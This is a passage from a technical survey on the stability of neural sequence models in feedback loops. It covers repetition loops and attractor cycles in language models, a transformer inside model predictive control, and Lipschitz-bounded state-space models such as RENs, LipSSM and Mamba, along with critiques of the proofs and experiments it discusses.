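Jones also used interval arithmetic, which tracks rigorous bounds on every number in a computation, to prove that at one setting the closed loop with the full transformer has two attracting cycles. In one, the output repeats " is it", and in the other it repeats a blank line, "The" and " existence". The closed loop therefore cannot be a contraction on the whole space at this setting. The proof guarantees convergence to the first cycle only from starting points within about $10^{-205}$ of it, so it gives little information about ordinary starting points.

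*The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models* (Backour, 2026) analysed the two-token loop with a coupling $L=a/2$. In the balanced case, $b=-a/2$, an equal mixture of the tokens becomes unstable at $L/\tau=2$, which is again the condition $a=4\tau$. To measure the coupling in Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E4B, Backour ran two pure continuations through each model and mixed only their logits. Over 50 steps on 1,000 test items, the median coupling stayed mostly above 2, and mixtures that started just above or below one half moved quickly to opposite ends.

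Raising the temperature in the feedback reversed this near the predicted value. But the test applied the two-token formula to recorded couplings, so it does not show that the full transformer switches at the same point.

Diffusion language models, which refine a whole text over many steps, can also feed a continuous state back. *A Dominant Self-Conditioning Direction Drives Repetition in Unconditional Continuous Diffusion Language Models* (2026) froze a simplified version of this feedback and applied it 200 times. The relative change per step fell from 0.116 to about 0.00009, which indicates that the process converges to a fixed point. The paper links the feedback to repetitive text.

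### Repetition loops and cycles

In ordinary generation, the best-known failure is a loop that repeats a phrase. Suppose the repeated token leads its closest competitor by a logit gap $\Delta$ at the weakest point of the loop. At a low temperature $T$, the chance of leaving the loop in one cycle is about $m\,e^{-\Delta/T}$, where $m$ is the number of ways to leave with this gap. Farid computed escape probabilities for twelve GPT-2 loops and found this dependence on temperature. That agreement follows from the softmax formula, so changes in the gap over time are more informative. In loops of GPT-2 and of Pythia, another family of language models, the gap grew with each repetition and then levelled off.

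Whether a loop can trap the text forever depends on this growth. If the gap after $c$ cycles were $\gamma\ln c$, the escape chance per cycle would fall like $c^{-\gamma/T}$. For $T<\gamma$ these chances have a finite sum, and the text might never leave. With a gap that levels off at $\Delta_\infty$, it leaves eventually, but perhaps not before the generation ends. Half of all runs are still in the loop after $N$ cycles at a temperature of about

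$$T_{1/2}\approx\frac{\Delta_\infty}{\ln(mN/\ln2)} .$$

For a gap of 5 and one exit, this temperature is 1.0 for 100 cycles and 0.52 for 10,000.

Farid also added three feedback controllers to GPT-2. One raised the temperature when a loop began, one returned the text to the start of the loop, and one adjusted the temperature continuously. All three removed exact repetition, but none produced more coherent text than the best fixed temperature. Farid's explanation is that the repeated text remains in the context, while the controllers act on the randomness.

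*Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation* (2026) gives a simple random model in which past choices influence later ones. The model explores its whole space above a critical temperature, but below that temperature each run stays in one of two regions. Unlike the two-token chain, this model has a continuous state that carries its history, so sampling alone does not ensure that its long-run behavior is independent of its starting point.

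Cycles also appear when the loop feeds back whole texts. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had models paraphrase a sentence, then paraphrase the result, and so on for 15 rounds. They used edit distance to score how similar each version was to the one two rounds earlier, with 1 meaning identical. For English sentences, the score was 0.60 for Llama3-70B, 0.81 for GPT-4o and 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B. A text that never changed would also score 1, but consecutive versions differed more than alternate ones, which indicates a cycle of length two. Similarly, greedy selection in the two-token model alternates between 0 and 1 when $a=-8$ and $b=4$.

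The cycle persisted when Wang and colleagues switched between prompts or between four models. Translating a text back and forth produced similar cycles, as did polishing a text. However, the loop kept the most probable of ten candidates in each round, so it resembles greedy selection more than ordinary sampling.

*Chaos in reason* (2026) applies tests for chaos to the hidden states and text of models that reason step by step. But according to Farid, nobody has yet measured how fast, on average, a small early error grows over the following tokens.

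### A transformer in a physical control loop

Stability theory fits better when a transformer helps control a machine. *Stable Transformer-Actor-Critic Model Predictive Control* (Marino, Modugno and Cognetti, 2026) combines a transformer with model predictive control (MPC), which plans several steps ahead by minimizing a cost, carries out the first step and plans again. The transformer reads recent measurements and sets the weights in the cost. Positions, velocities and cost weights are all continuous, and a small difference between two runs has a physical meaning.

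The analysis assumes bounded states and control inputs, smooth dynamics that a controller can stabilize, a strongly convex planning problem, and bounded transformer inputs. It treats the transformer block as a system that updates an internal sequence at every time step. The internal sequence supplies the queries, and the measurements supply the keys and values. Attention is therefore Lipschitz in the internal sequence, as it is over a fixed memory. The first theorem states that two runs of the block forget their starting difference if

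$$A=\Big(\alpha_2+\prod_i\|W_i\|_\infty\Big)\,L_{\text{norm}}\,(\alpha_1+L_{\text{attention}})<1 .$$

Here $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ weight the residual connections, and the $W_i$ are the feedforward matrices. In training, Marino and colleagues set the normalization's $\epsilon$ to about 0.1, which makes $L_{\text{norm}}$ about 6.3 for a learned scale of 1 and no lower limit on token size. The product $\alpha_1\alpha_2$ must then be below 0.16, even if the attention and feedforward weights are zero. A standard transformer could not meet this condition because both of its residual weights equal 1.

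The printed proof also has a gap because its formula for $L_{\text{norm}}$ treats the divisor in layer normalization as constant. Take a token with 64 coordinates, mean 0, standard deviation 1 and one coordinate equal to 4. For negligible $\epsilon$, moving that coordinate slightly can change the output by about 4.1 times as much in the proof's norm, but the formula gives 1.97. The true constant can grow with the square root of the token's width, so the condition does not prove stability for wide tokens.

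The second theorem covers the complete loop. Let $\rho<1$ be the rate at which MPC with fixed cost weights brings two runs together. Let $\gamma_z$ limit the effect of the transformer on the machine and $\gamma_x$ the effect of the machine on the transformer. The loop is contractive up to disturbances if

$$(1-\rho)(1-A)>\gamma_z\gamma_x .$$

For example, $\rho=0.9$ and $A=0.5$ allow a product of gains below 0.05. Because of disturbances, the runs don't merge completely, but they end up within a fixed distance of each other.

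Marino and colleagues penalized violations of this condition during training and tested the controllers in simulation under strong noise. The tasks were to fly a quadrotor to a target, fly it around obstacles, and have four robots swap places without colliding. In the obstacle task, the two controllers trained without a penalty diverged, while the one trained with the penalty for the whole loop had no collisions. The table gives results for the other two tasks.

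| Controller | Quadrotor flying to a target, final error | Four robots, trials with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward network with MPC | diverged in 10 of 10 runs | 50.0% |
| Transformer, no penalty | 0.85 m | 37.5% |
| Transformer, penalty for $A\ge1$ only | 0.22 m | 33.3% |
| Transformer, penalty for the whole loop | 0.15 m | 0% |

The results support penalizing the whole loop, since stability of the transformer alone did not prevent collisions. But the samples are small. With no collisions in 15 trials, the true rate could be as high as 18% at the 95% confidence level. The first two collision rates must come from a different number of trials, since no whole number of collisions out of 15 gives those rates. A penalty also does not guarantee that the trained network meets the condition, so certifying the network requires a separate check.

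Quadratic constraints also work in related feedback loops that contain no transformer. In *Regularized Model Predictive Control via Contractivity and Implicit Lur'e Analysis* (2026), Shima, Gokhale and colleagues use multipliers to derive matrix inequalities that prove contraction for MPC with additional cost terms.

### What to certify about text

Contraction is desirable for the quadrotor because two flights with slightly different measurements should end in nearly the same place. In text generation, it can mean that the question stops affecting the output. Backour proved that if the coupling stays below the threshold and neither token is favoured overall, a 70/30 mixture of two continuations and a 30/70 mixture become indistinguishable. Above the threshold, the continuation with the larger share takes over, which also loses the information in the mixture.

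Soatto and colleagues leave stability to future work and study controllability, which is close to its opposite. They ask whether a user can steer the last few tokens of a conversation from any starting point to any target. They prove that this is possible if, with all other tokens fixed, the model's next output is a one-to-one function of one particular earlier token and can take every possible value. This condition is strong because it fails whenever two choices of that token lead to the same output. They assume, without proof, that well-trained models have a similar property.

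Stability would be more useful if it meant that questions with the same meaning get answers with the same meaning. Stating this precisely requires a measure of meaning. Soatto and colleagues define a meaning as a set of sentences that a trained classifier treats as equivalent. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) represents each generated text as a vector of 1,536 numbers from a separate embedding model. It accepts a claimed attractor only if the attractor appears in more than one view of the data. With either method, a certificate would also depend on a second neural network.

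The most concrete specification in this work is the safety condition that a chatbot stay out of a set of toxic sentences. Soatto and colleagues propose enforcing it by changing how the chatbot selects tokens, much as a robot's planner avoids obstacles. Ordinary sampling gives every token a positive probability, so it can at best satisfy such a condition with high probability. If the chance of entering the set is at most one in a million at each step, the chance over 1,000 tokens is at most 0.1%.

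A selection rule that rejects forbidden tokens can give an absolute guarantee without a Lipschitz bound on the network. This works for a list of banned strings, which a program can check exactly. For toxicity, the guarantee is only as good as the classifier that defines it.

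## State-space and linear recurrent models with a bounded gain

A recurrent model stores information about past tokens in a fixed-size state that it updates once per token, whereas a transformer attends to its context for every token. If the update is linear, an engineer can compute the model's gain exactly. The engineer can also design the model so that its gain stays below a chosen number throughout training.

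### The gain of a single state

State-space models process a sequence with a linear recurrence. The simplest one has a single number $h$ as its state:

$$h_{t+1}=ah_t+bu_t,\qquad y_t=ch_t .$$

Each input adds to the state, and its contribution is multiplied by $a$ at each later step. For $|a|<1$, the gain from the whole input sequence to the whole output sequence is $|bc|/(1-|a|)$ in the Euclidean norm. The model is linear, so this gain is also its Lipschitz constant. With $a=0.9$ and $b=c=1$, the gain is 10, and a constant input of 1 gradually drives the output to 10. Setting $b=\sqrt{1-a^2}$, which keeps the state about as large as a random input, lowers the gain to 4.4.

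The certificate for a gain of 10 fits on one line:

$$100u_t^2-y_t^2\;=\;10h_{t+1}^2-10h_t^2+0.9\,(h_t-10u_t)^2 .$$

Summing over time from $h_0=0$ cancels all the terms in $h^2$ except the last, which is nonnegative, so the total of $y_t^2$ is at most 100 times the total of $u_t^2$. Here $10h^2$ acts as stored energy, as log-sum-exp did in the game-learning loops.

A longer memory raises the gain. With $a=0.999$ and $b=c=1$, the gain is 1,000. Reducing it to 1 requires $bc=0.001$, so each input adds at most a thousandth of its size to any later output. A chain of $k$ delays avoids this by outputting every input at full size $k$ steps later with a gain of 1, but it needs $k$ states.

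### The bounded-real lemma

With vectors, the recurrence is $h_{t+1}=Ah_t+Bu_t$ and $y_t=Ch_t+Du_t$. The bounded-real lemma, which Massai, Zakwan and Ferrari-Trecate (2025), in *L2RU*, use as their starting point, replaces the stored energy $10h^2$ with $h^{\top}Ph$. The system is stable with gain below $\gamma$ exactly when, for some positive definite matrix $P$, the energy gained in one step is always less than $\gamma^2\|u\|^2-\|y\|^2$:

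$$(Ah+Bu)^{\top}P\,(Ah+Bu)-h^{\top}Ph\;<\;\gamma^2\|u\|^2-\|Ch+Du\|^2$$

for all $h$ and $u$ that are not both zero. Both sides are quadratic in $h$ and $u$, so this is a matrix inequality. It is linear in $P$ and $\gamma^2$, and a semidefinite program finds the smallest gain bound.

Yoshino, Uchida and colleagues (2026), in *LipSSM*, use an extension of this condition for layers that apply an activation to the linear output, $y_t=\sigma(Ch_t+Du_t)$. If the activation has slopes between 0 and 1, the neuron inequalities of LipSDP supply the missing information. For the differences between two runs, the condition requires

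$$\Delta u^{\top}Q_{\text{in}}\Delta u-\Delta y^{\top}Q_{\text{out}}\Delta y\;\ge\;\Delta h_{t+1}^{\top}P\Delta h_{t+1}-\Delta h_t^{\top}P\Delta h_t+2\Delta y^{\top}V(C\Delta h_t+D\Delta u-\Delta y),$$

where $V$ is a diagonal matrix with one positive weight per neuron. The last term is nonnegative for the real activation, and the terms with $P$ cancel when summed over time. The weighted output change is then at most the weighted input change. If the next layer takes $Q_{\text{out}}$ as its own $Q_{\text{in}}$, the inequalities chain together. As in ECLipsE, the bound for the whole stack can then be much smaller than the product of the layers' constants.

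### Keeping the bound during training

Ordinary gradient descent can move a model's matrices outside the set that satisfies such a condition. A free parametrization prevents this by turning any list of real numbers into an admissible model. For one state, an example is

$$a=\tanh\theta,\qquad b=1,\qquad c=\gamma(1-|a|)\tanh\varphi ,$$

which has gain below $\gamma$ for all real $\theta$ and $\varphi$. Training can adjust these two numbers freely, and every intermediate model has the certificate.

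Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021), in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks*, developed such a parametrization for a nonlinear recurrent model, the REN. Its state $x$ and neuron outputs $w$ follow

$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+B_2u_t+B_1w_t+b_x,\qquad w_t=\sigma(C_1x_t+D_{12}u_t+D_{11}w_t+b_v).$$

The neuron outputs appear on both sides of the second equation, so neurons can feed each other within one time step. Deep feedforward networks are a special case. But the equation can have several solutions. For example, both 0 and 1 solve $w=\max(0,2w-1)$.

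The 2021 tutorial *Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning* gives the matrix condition for a contracting REN, in which the effect of different starting states decays exponentially between two runs with the same inputs. One block of the matrix is $2\Lambda-\Lambda D_{11}-D_{11}^{\top}\Lambda$, where $\Lambda$ is a diagonal matrix of neuron weights. This block must be positive definite, which also guarantees a unique solution for $w_t$. With one neuron, it requires $D_{11}<1$. To satisfy the whole condition automatically, the parametrization sets the matrix equal to $X^{\top}X+\varepsilon I$, which is positive definite for any $X$, and computes the model's weights from its blocks. Similar constructions enforce a chosen Lipschitz bound.

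Solving for $w_t$ at every step makes RENs slow. Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2025), in *R2DN*, set $D_{11}=0$ and replace the activation with a deep network $\phi$ whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1. The linear part takes the outputs $w$ of this network and the external input $u$, and produces the network's next input $v$ and the model's output $y$. Its parametrization guarantees, for runs that start from the same state,

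$$\sum_t\Big(\|\Delta v_t\|^2+\tfrac1\gamma\|\Delta y_t\|^2\Big)\;\le\;\sum_t\Big(\|\Delta w_t\|^2+\gamma\|\Delta u_t\|^2\Big).$$

Since $\|\Delta w_t\|\le\|\Delta v_t\|$, the terms for the network cancel, and the whole model has Lipschitz constant at most $\gamma$.

This is a small-gain argument, which can be conservative. Consider $x_{t+1}=0.5x_t-1.2\,\varphi(x_t)$, where $\varphi$ has slopes between 0 and 1. The right-hand side has slopes between $-0.7$ and $0.5$, so the loop is a contraction, but the product of gains is $1.2/(1-0.5)=2.4$, above the small-gain limit of 1. Writing $\varphi(x)=\tfrac12(x+\psi(x))$ gives $x_{t+1}=-0.1x_t-0.6\,\psi(x_t)$, where $\psi$ still has Lipschitz constant 1, and the product falls to 0.67. The linear part and the network are trained together, so training can reach the second form. Barbara and colleagues make a similar argument with scaling matrices.

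RENs have been useful in system identification (learning a machine's behaviour from recorded inputs and outputs), state estimation, reinforcement learning and power electronics. Barbara and colleagues report that R2DNs train and run up to ten times faster than RENs, with similar test performance, on identification, estimation, control and sequential image classification. Both designs have a built-in bound, so this comparison does not measure how much the bound reduces speed or test performance.

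### State-space layers with a prescribed gain

Massai and colleagues stack linear systems $g_i$ and nonlinear functions $\mu_i$ with a skip connection around each pair, $y_i=y_{i-1}+\mu_i(g_i(y_{i-1}))$. If $g_i$ has gain $\gamma_i$ and $\mu_i$ has Lipschitz constant $\zeta_i$, the layer has gain at most $1+\gamma_i\zeta_i$. The model divides its output matrix by the product of these factors, so the total gain never exceeds the chosen limit. The same limit also bounds the Lipschitz constant, because the recurrences are linear. The product of the factors can grow quickly with depth, as in a transformer with ordinary residual connections.

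They give two parametrizations for the linear systems. The first can represent almost every system with gain below $\gamma$ that has equal numbers of inputs, states and outputs. Its matrix $A$ is dense, so a program must compute the states one after another. The second makes $A$ a diagonal matrix of complex numbers, which allows a parallel scan to compute the states in a number of sequential steps that grows only logarithmically with sequence length. This parametrization fixes a diagonal $P$ in advance and shrinks $B$ and $C$ until the bounded-real condition holds.

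With a diagonal $P$, a model's actual gain can be far below the certified limit. Suppose two states with $a=0.9$ receive the same input and the output is their difference. The output is always zero, but no diagonal $P$ certifies a gain below 10.5, because it has no off-diagonal entries to account for the two states moving together. Massai and colleagues found a similar gap when they trained the dense and diagonal versions to imitate a linear system with eight states and gain 3. The dense version recovered the correct gain with a limit slightly above 3. The diagonal version's gain stayed well below 3 even with a limit of 12, and its error was larger at every limit.

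They also trained complete three-layer models on Cascaded Tanks, a benchmark in which a model predicts the water level in two connected tanks. The dense version had 1,358 parameters, trained in 83 seconds and reached a test error of 0.316, which would have ranked about 6th among the published entries. The diagonal version had 1,385 parameters, trained in 13 seconds and reached a test error of 0.430, which would have ranked about 16th.

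However, the gain limit in this test was trainable, so the result does not show how a fixed limit would affect performance. The nonlinear functions were gated linear units, which multiply one linear function of the input by a sigmoid of another. They have a finite gain because a sigmoid is at most 1, but in general they have no global Lipschitz constant. The Lipschitz bound therefore does not apply to these models without further limits.

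*Free Parametrization of L_2-Bounded Structured State-Space Controllers for Nonlinear Control* (2026) uses the diagonal version as a controller. If the machine being controlled has gain 4, the small-gain theorem guarantees that the loop stays stable throughout training as long as the controller's gain stays below 0.25. The engineer must know an upper bound on the machine's gain beforehand.

### A bound that passes between layers

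Yoshino and colleagues avoid the product of layer bounds by parametrizing the chained condition directly. After a change of variables, it says that a single matrix $M$ for each layer has norm at most 1. They compute $M=(I+N)^{-1}(I-N)$ with $N=K+Y$, where $K^{\top}=-K$ and $Y$ has no negative eigenvalues. For every vector $v$,

$$\|(I+N)v\|^2-\|(I-N)v\|^2=4v^{\top}Nv=4v^{\top}Yv\ge0 ,$$

which implies $\|M\|\le1$. Both $K$ and $Y$ are easy to build from free parameters.

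They tested the model, LipSSM, on the system $x_t=\alpha x_{t-1}+u_t$, $y_t=\tanh x_t$, whose Lipschitz constant is $1/(1-\alpha)$. They compared it with LipKernel, an earlier design by Pauli and colleagues whose convolutions read only a fixed number of past inputs. Both models had a Lipschitz limit of 10. The errors in the table are mean squared errors divided by the size of the signal.

| $\alpha$ | Lipschitz constant of the system | Error of best LipKernel | Error of LipSSM | Measured sensitivity of LipSSM |
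|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.129 | 0.0005 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.175 | 0.0006 | 1.9 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.430 | 0.0031 | 6.0 |

LipSSM had only 50 parameters, but it took about 100 minutes to train and ran roughly ten times more slowly than LipKernel, which trained in 10 minutes. Its longer memory cannot explain the whole advantage, because at $\alpha=0.1$ an input from three steps earlier contributes only a thousandth of its size, so a short window should be enough. The low sensitivity at $\alpha=0.9$ is less surprising, because the system reaches its constant of 10 only when slow inputs keep the state near zero, and the random training inputs rarely do.

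In another test, Yoshino and colleagues set the limit to 1 and searched for the most sensitive combination of weights and input. They reached at least 0.996 for every depth and state size they tried. Some LipSSMs therefore nearly reach the limit, but a trained model can be far below it, as the table shows.

### What a bounded gain excludes

A model that stores one token and includes it in each of its next $n$ outputs has a Lipschitz constant of at least $\sqrt n$, as does attention when $n$ queries read the same token. For the gain to stay bounded over all sequence lengths, the stored token must therefore fade or the model must stop reading it.

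Requiring contraction is more restrictive. To track whether a word has appeared an odd or even number of times, a model needs two states that stay apart however long the text is. In a contracting model, the states of two runs that read the same words from some point on approach each other exponentially, until rounding errors exceed the difference. Barbara and colleagues note that small nonlinear recurrent models can solve state-tracking tasks that large linear ones cannot. Enforcing contraction gives up part of this advantage on long sequences.

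### Models that choose what to remember

The recurrent models used for language keep more control over their memory. In selective models such as Mamba, each token determines how much of the old state to keep, what to write and what to read. With $z_t$ for the normalized token,

$$h_t=\alpha(z_t)\odot h_{t-1}+\beta(z_t),\qquad y_t=C(z_t)h_t .$$

The bounded-real lemma no longer applies, since it requires fixed matrices. If all gates $\alpha$ stay between 0 and some $\rho<1$, one can treat them as uncertain gains and bound the state. But the difference between two runs includes the product $\Delta\alpha\odot h$, so a Lipschitz constant also requires a bound on the state $h$.

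Pethick proved a bound for such a model with normalized inputs, sigmoid gates and linear writes and readouts. Let $R$ be the greatest length of a normalized token, $r_a$ the length of the longest row of the gate matrix, and $\rho$ the largest value any gate can take on such tokens. The Lipschitz constant is at most

$$\frac{\|W_O\|\|W_V\|}{1-\rho}\Big(1+\frac{R\,r_a}{4(1-\rho)}\Big)$$

for every sequence length. The state can never be longer than $R\|W_V\|/(1-\rho)$. Moving a token by $\delta$ changes what it writes by at most $\|W_V\|\delta$ and each gate by at most $r_a\delta/4$, and the state multiplies the gate change. Each effect then fades by at least the factor $\rho$ per step, which contributes the outer $1/(1-\rho)$. The theorem assumes a normalization layer with Lipschitz constant 1. With the usual small $\epsilon$, the bound would be hundreds of times larger.

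The next table lists the formula's values when $R=32$, $r_a=0.05$ and the other two matrices have norm 1. The last column gives the actual sensitivity of one state, with its gate at $\rho$, to a steady input that points along the state's gate and write weights.

| Largest gate $\rho$ | Steps for memory to halve | Bound with fixed gates | Bound with input-dependent gates | Sensitivity to a steady input |
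|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 10 | 50 | 24 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 100 | 4,100 | 258 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 1,000 | 401,000 | 2,600 |

The bound grows as $1/(1-\rho)^2$, while the last column grows only as $1/(1-\rho)$ because a sigmoid is nearly flat when its output is close to 1. So the true constant for long memories may be much smaller than the bound, though a steady input need not be the worst case.

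Limiting the gates also restricts the weights. To keep a gate at or below 0.9 for every token vector of length 32, its bias can be at most $2.2-32r_a$. With $r_a=0.05$ and the largest allowed bias, an ordinary token produces a gate of about 0.65. With $r_a=1$, the bias must be below $-29$, and an ordinary token produces a gate so close to zero that almost none of the state survives each step. Under this certificate, a model therefore can't have both useful memory and a gate that responds strongly to its input.

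Pethick extends the argument to Mamba, Mamba-2 and gated linear attention, provided the input-dependent writes and readouts are bounded and Lipschitz on normalized tokens. The paper's language experiments use small character-level transformers and do not test a certified state-space model. A Mamba block also multiplies the output of its recurrence by a gate, which adds another product like the one in SwiGLU.

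### Stability results for Mamba

Several papers prove stability properties of Mamba that are weaker than a bounded gain. *Mamba State-Space Models Are Lyapunov-Stable Learners* (2024) proves that if a small change to the state and input at one step does not grow exponentially in later states, it does not grow exponentially in the outputs either. The recurrence $h_{t+1}=h_t+u_t$ satisfies this condition, because a change at one step stays the same size in all later states. Its gain is still infinite, because small changes at every step can add up without limit.

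*Sparse Mamba* (2024) modifies Mamba-2 by replacing every nonnegative entry of the diagonal state matrix with $-10^{-5}$. The gate for an entry $a$ is $e^{\Delta a}$, where the step size $\Delta>0$ depends on the token, so a negative $a$ makes the state decay when nothing is written to it. With $\Delta=1$, however, the gate is 0.99999, so the state takes about 69,000 steps to halve, and the one-state recurrence has a gain of about 100,000.

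*Regularity and Stability Properties of Selective SSMs with Discontinuous Gating* (2025) gives sufficient conditions for input-to-state stability in continuous time, even when gates jump. Input-to-state stability means that the state is bounded by a decaying term that depends on its starting value, plus a function of the largest input. The paper calls its conditions strong. It also treats the schedule of gate values as externally given, whereas in a language model changing a token changes both the gates and what the model writes. The paper also turns its criterion into a training penalty, which checks the criterion only at sampled points.

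### Scale and hybrid models

The largest L2RU or LipSSM model with a reported task result has 1,385 parameters. Massai and colleagues also ran linear systems with up to about 394,000 parameters, but only to measure speed. In 2025, Barbara and colleagues wrote that gain-bounded state-space models were "yet to be tested at scale", and Yoshino and colleagues left larger models to future work. No recurrent model with a prescribed gain seems to have been trained on language. Newhouse and colleagues trained Lipschitz-bounded transformers with 145 million parameters, though with a large loss of accuracy when the bound was small.

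Hybrid language models replace only some attention layers with recurrent ones, so a bound for the whole model still contains the constants of the remaining attention layers. Given the earlier bound of 257 for one attention head on normalized tokens, each attention layer with its residual connection contributes a factor of 258 if normalization has Lipschitz constant 1. Three such layers contribute a factor of about 17 million, before counting any recurrent or feedforward layers.

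An R2DN can also contain attention, because the network $\phi$ may be any function with Lipschitz constant at most 1. L2 attention divided by its Lipschitz bound meets this condition, but standard attention does not. The attention would only mix parts of the vector $v_t$ at one time step, so the model would still have to keep all information about earlier tokens in its fixed-size state.
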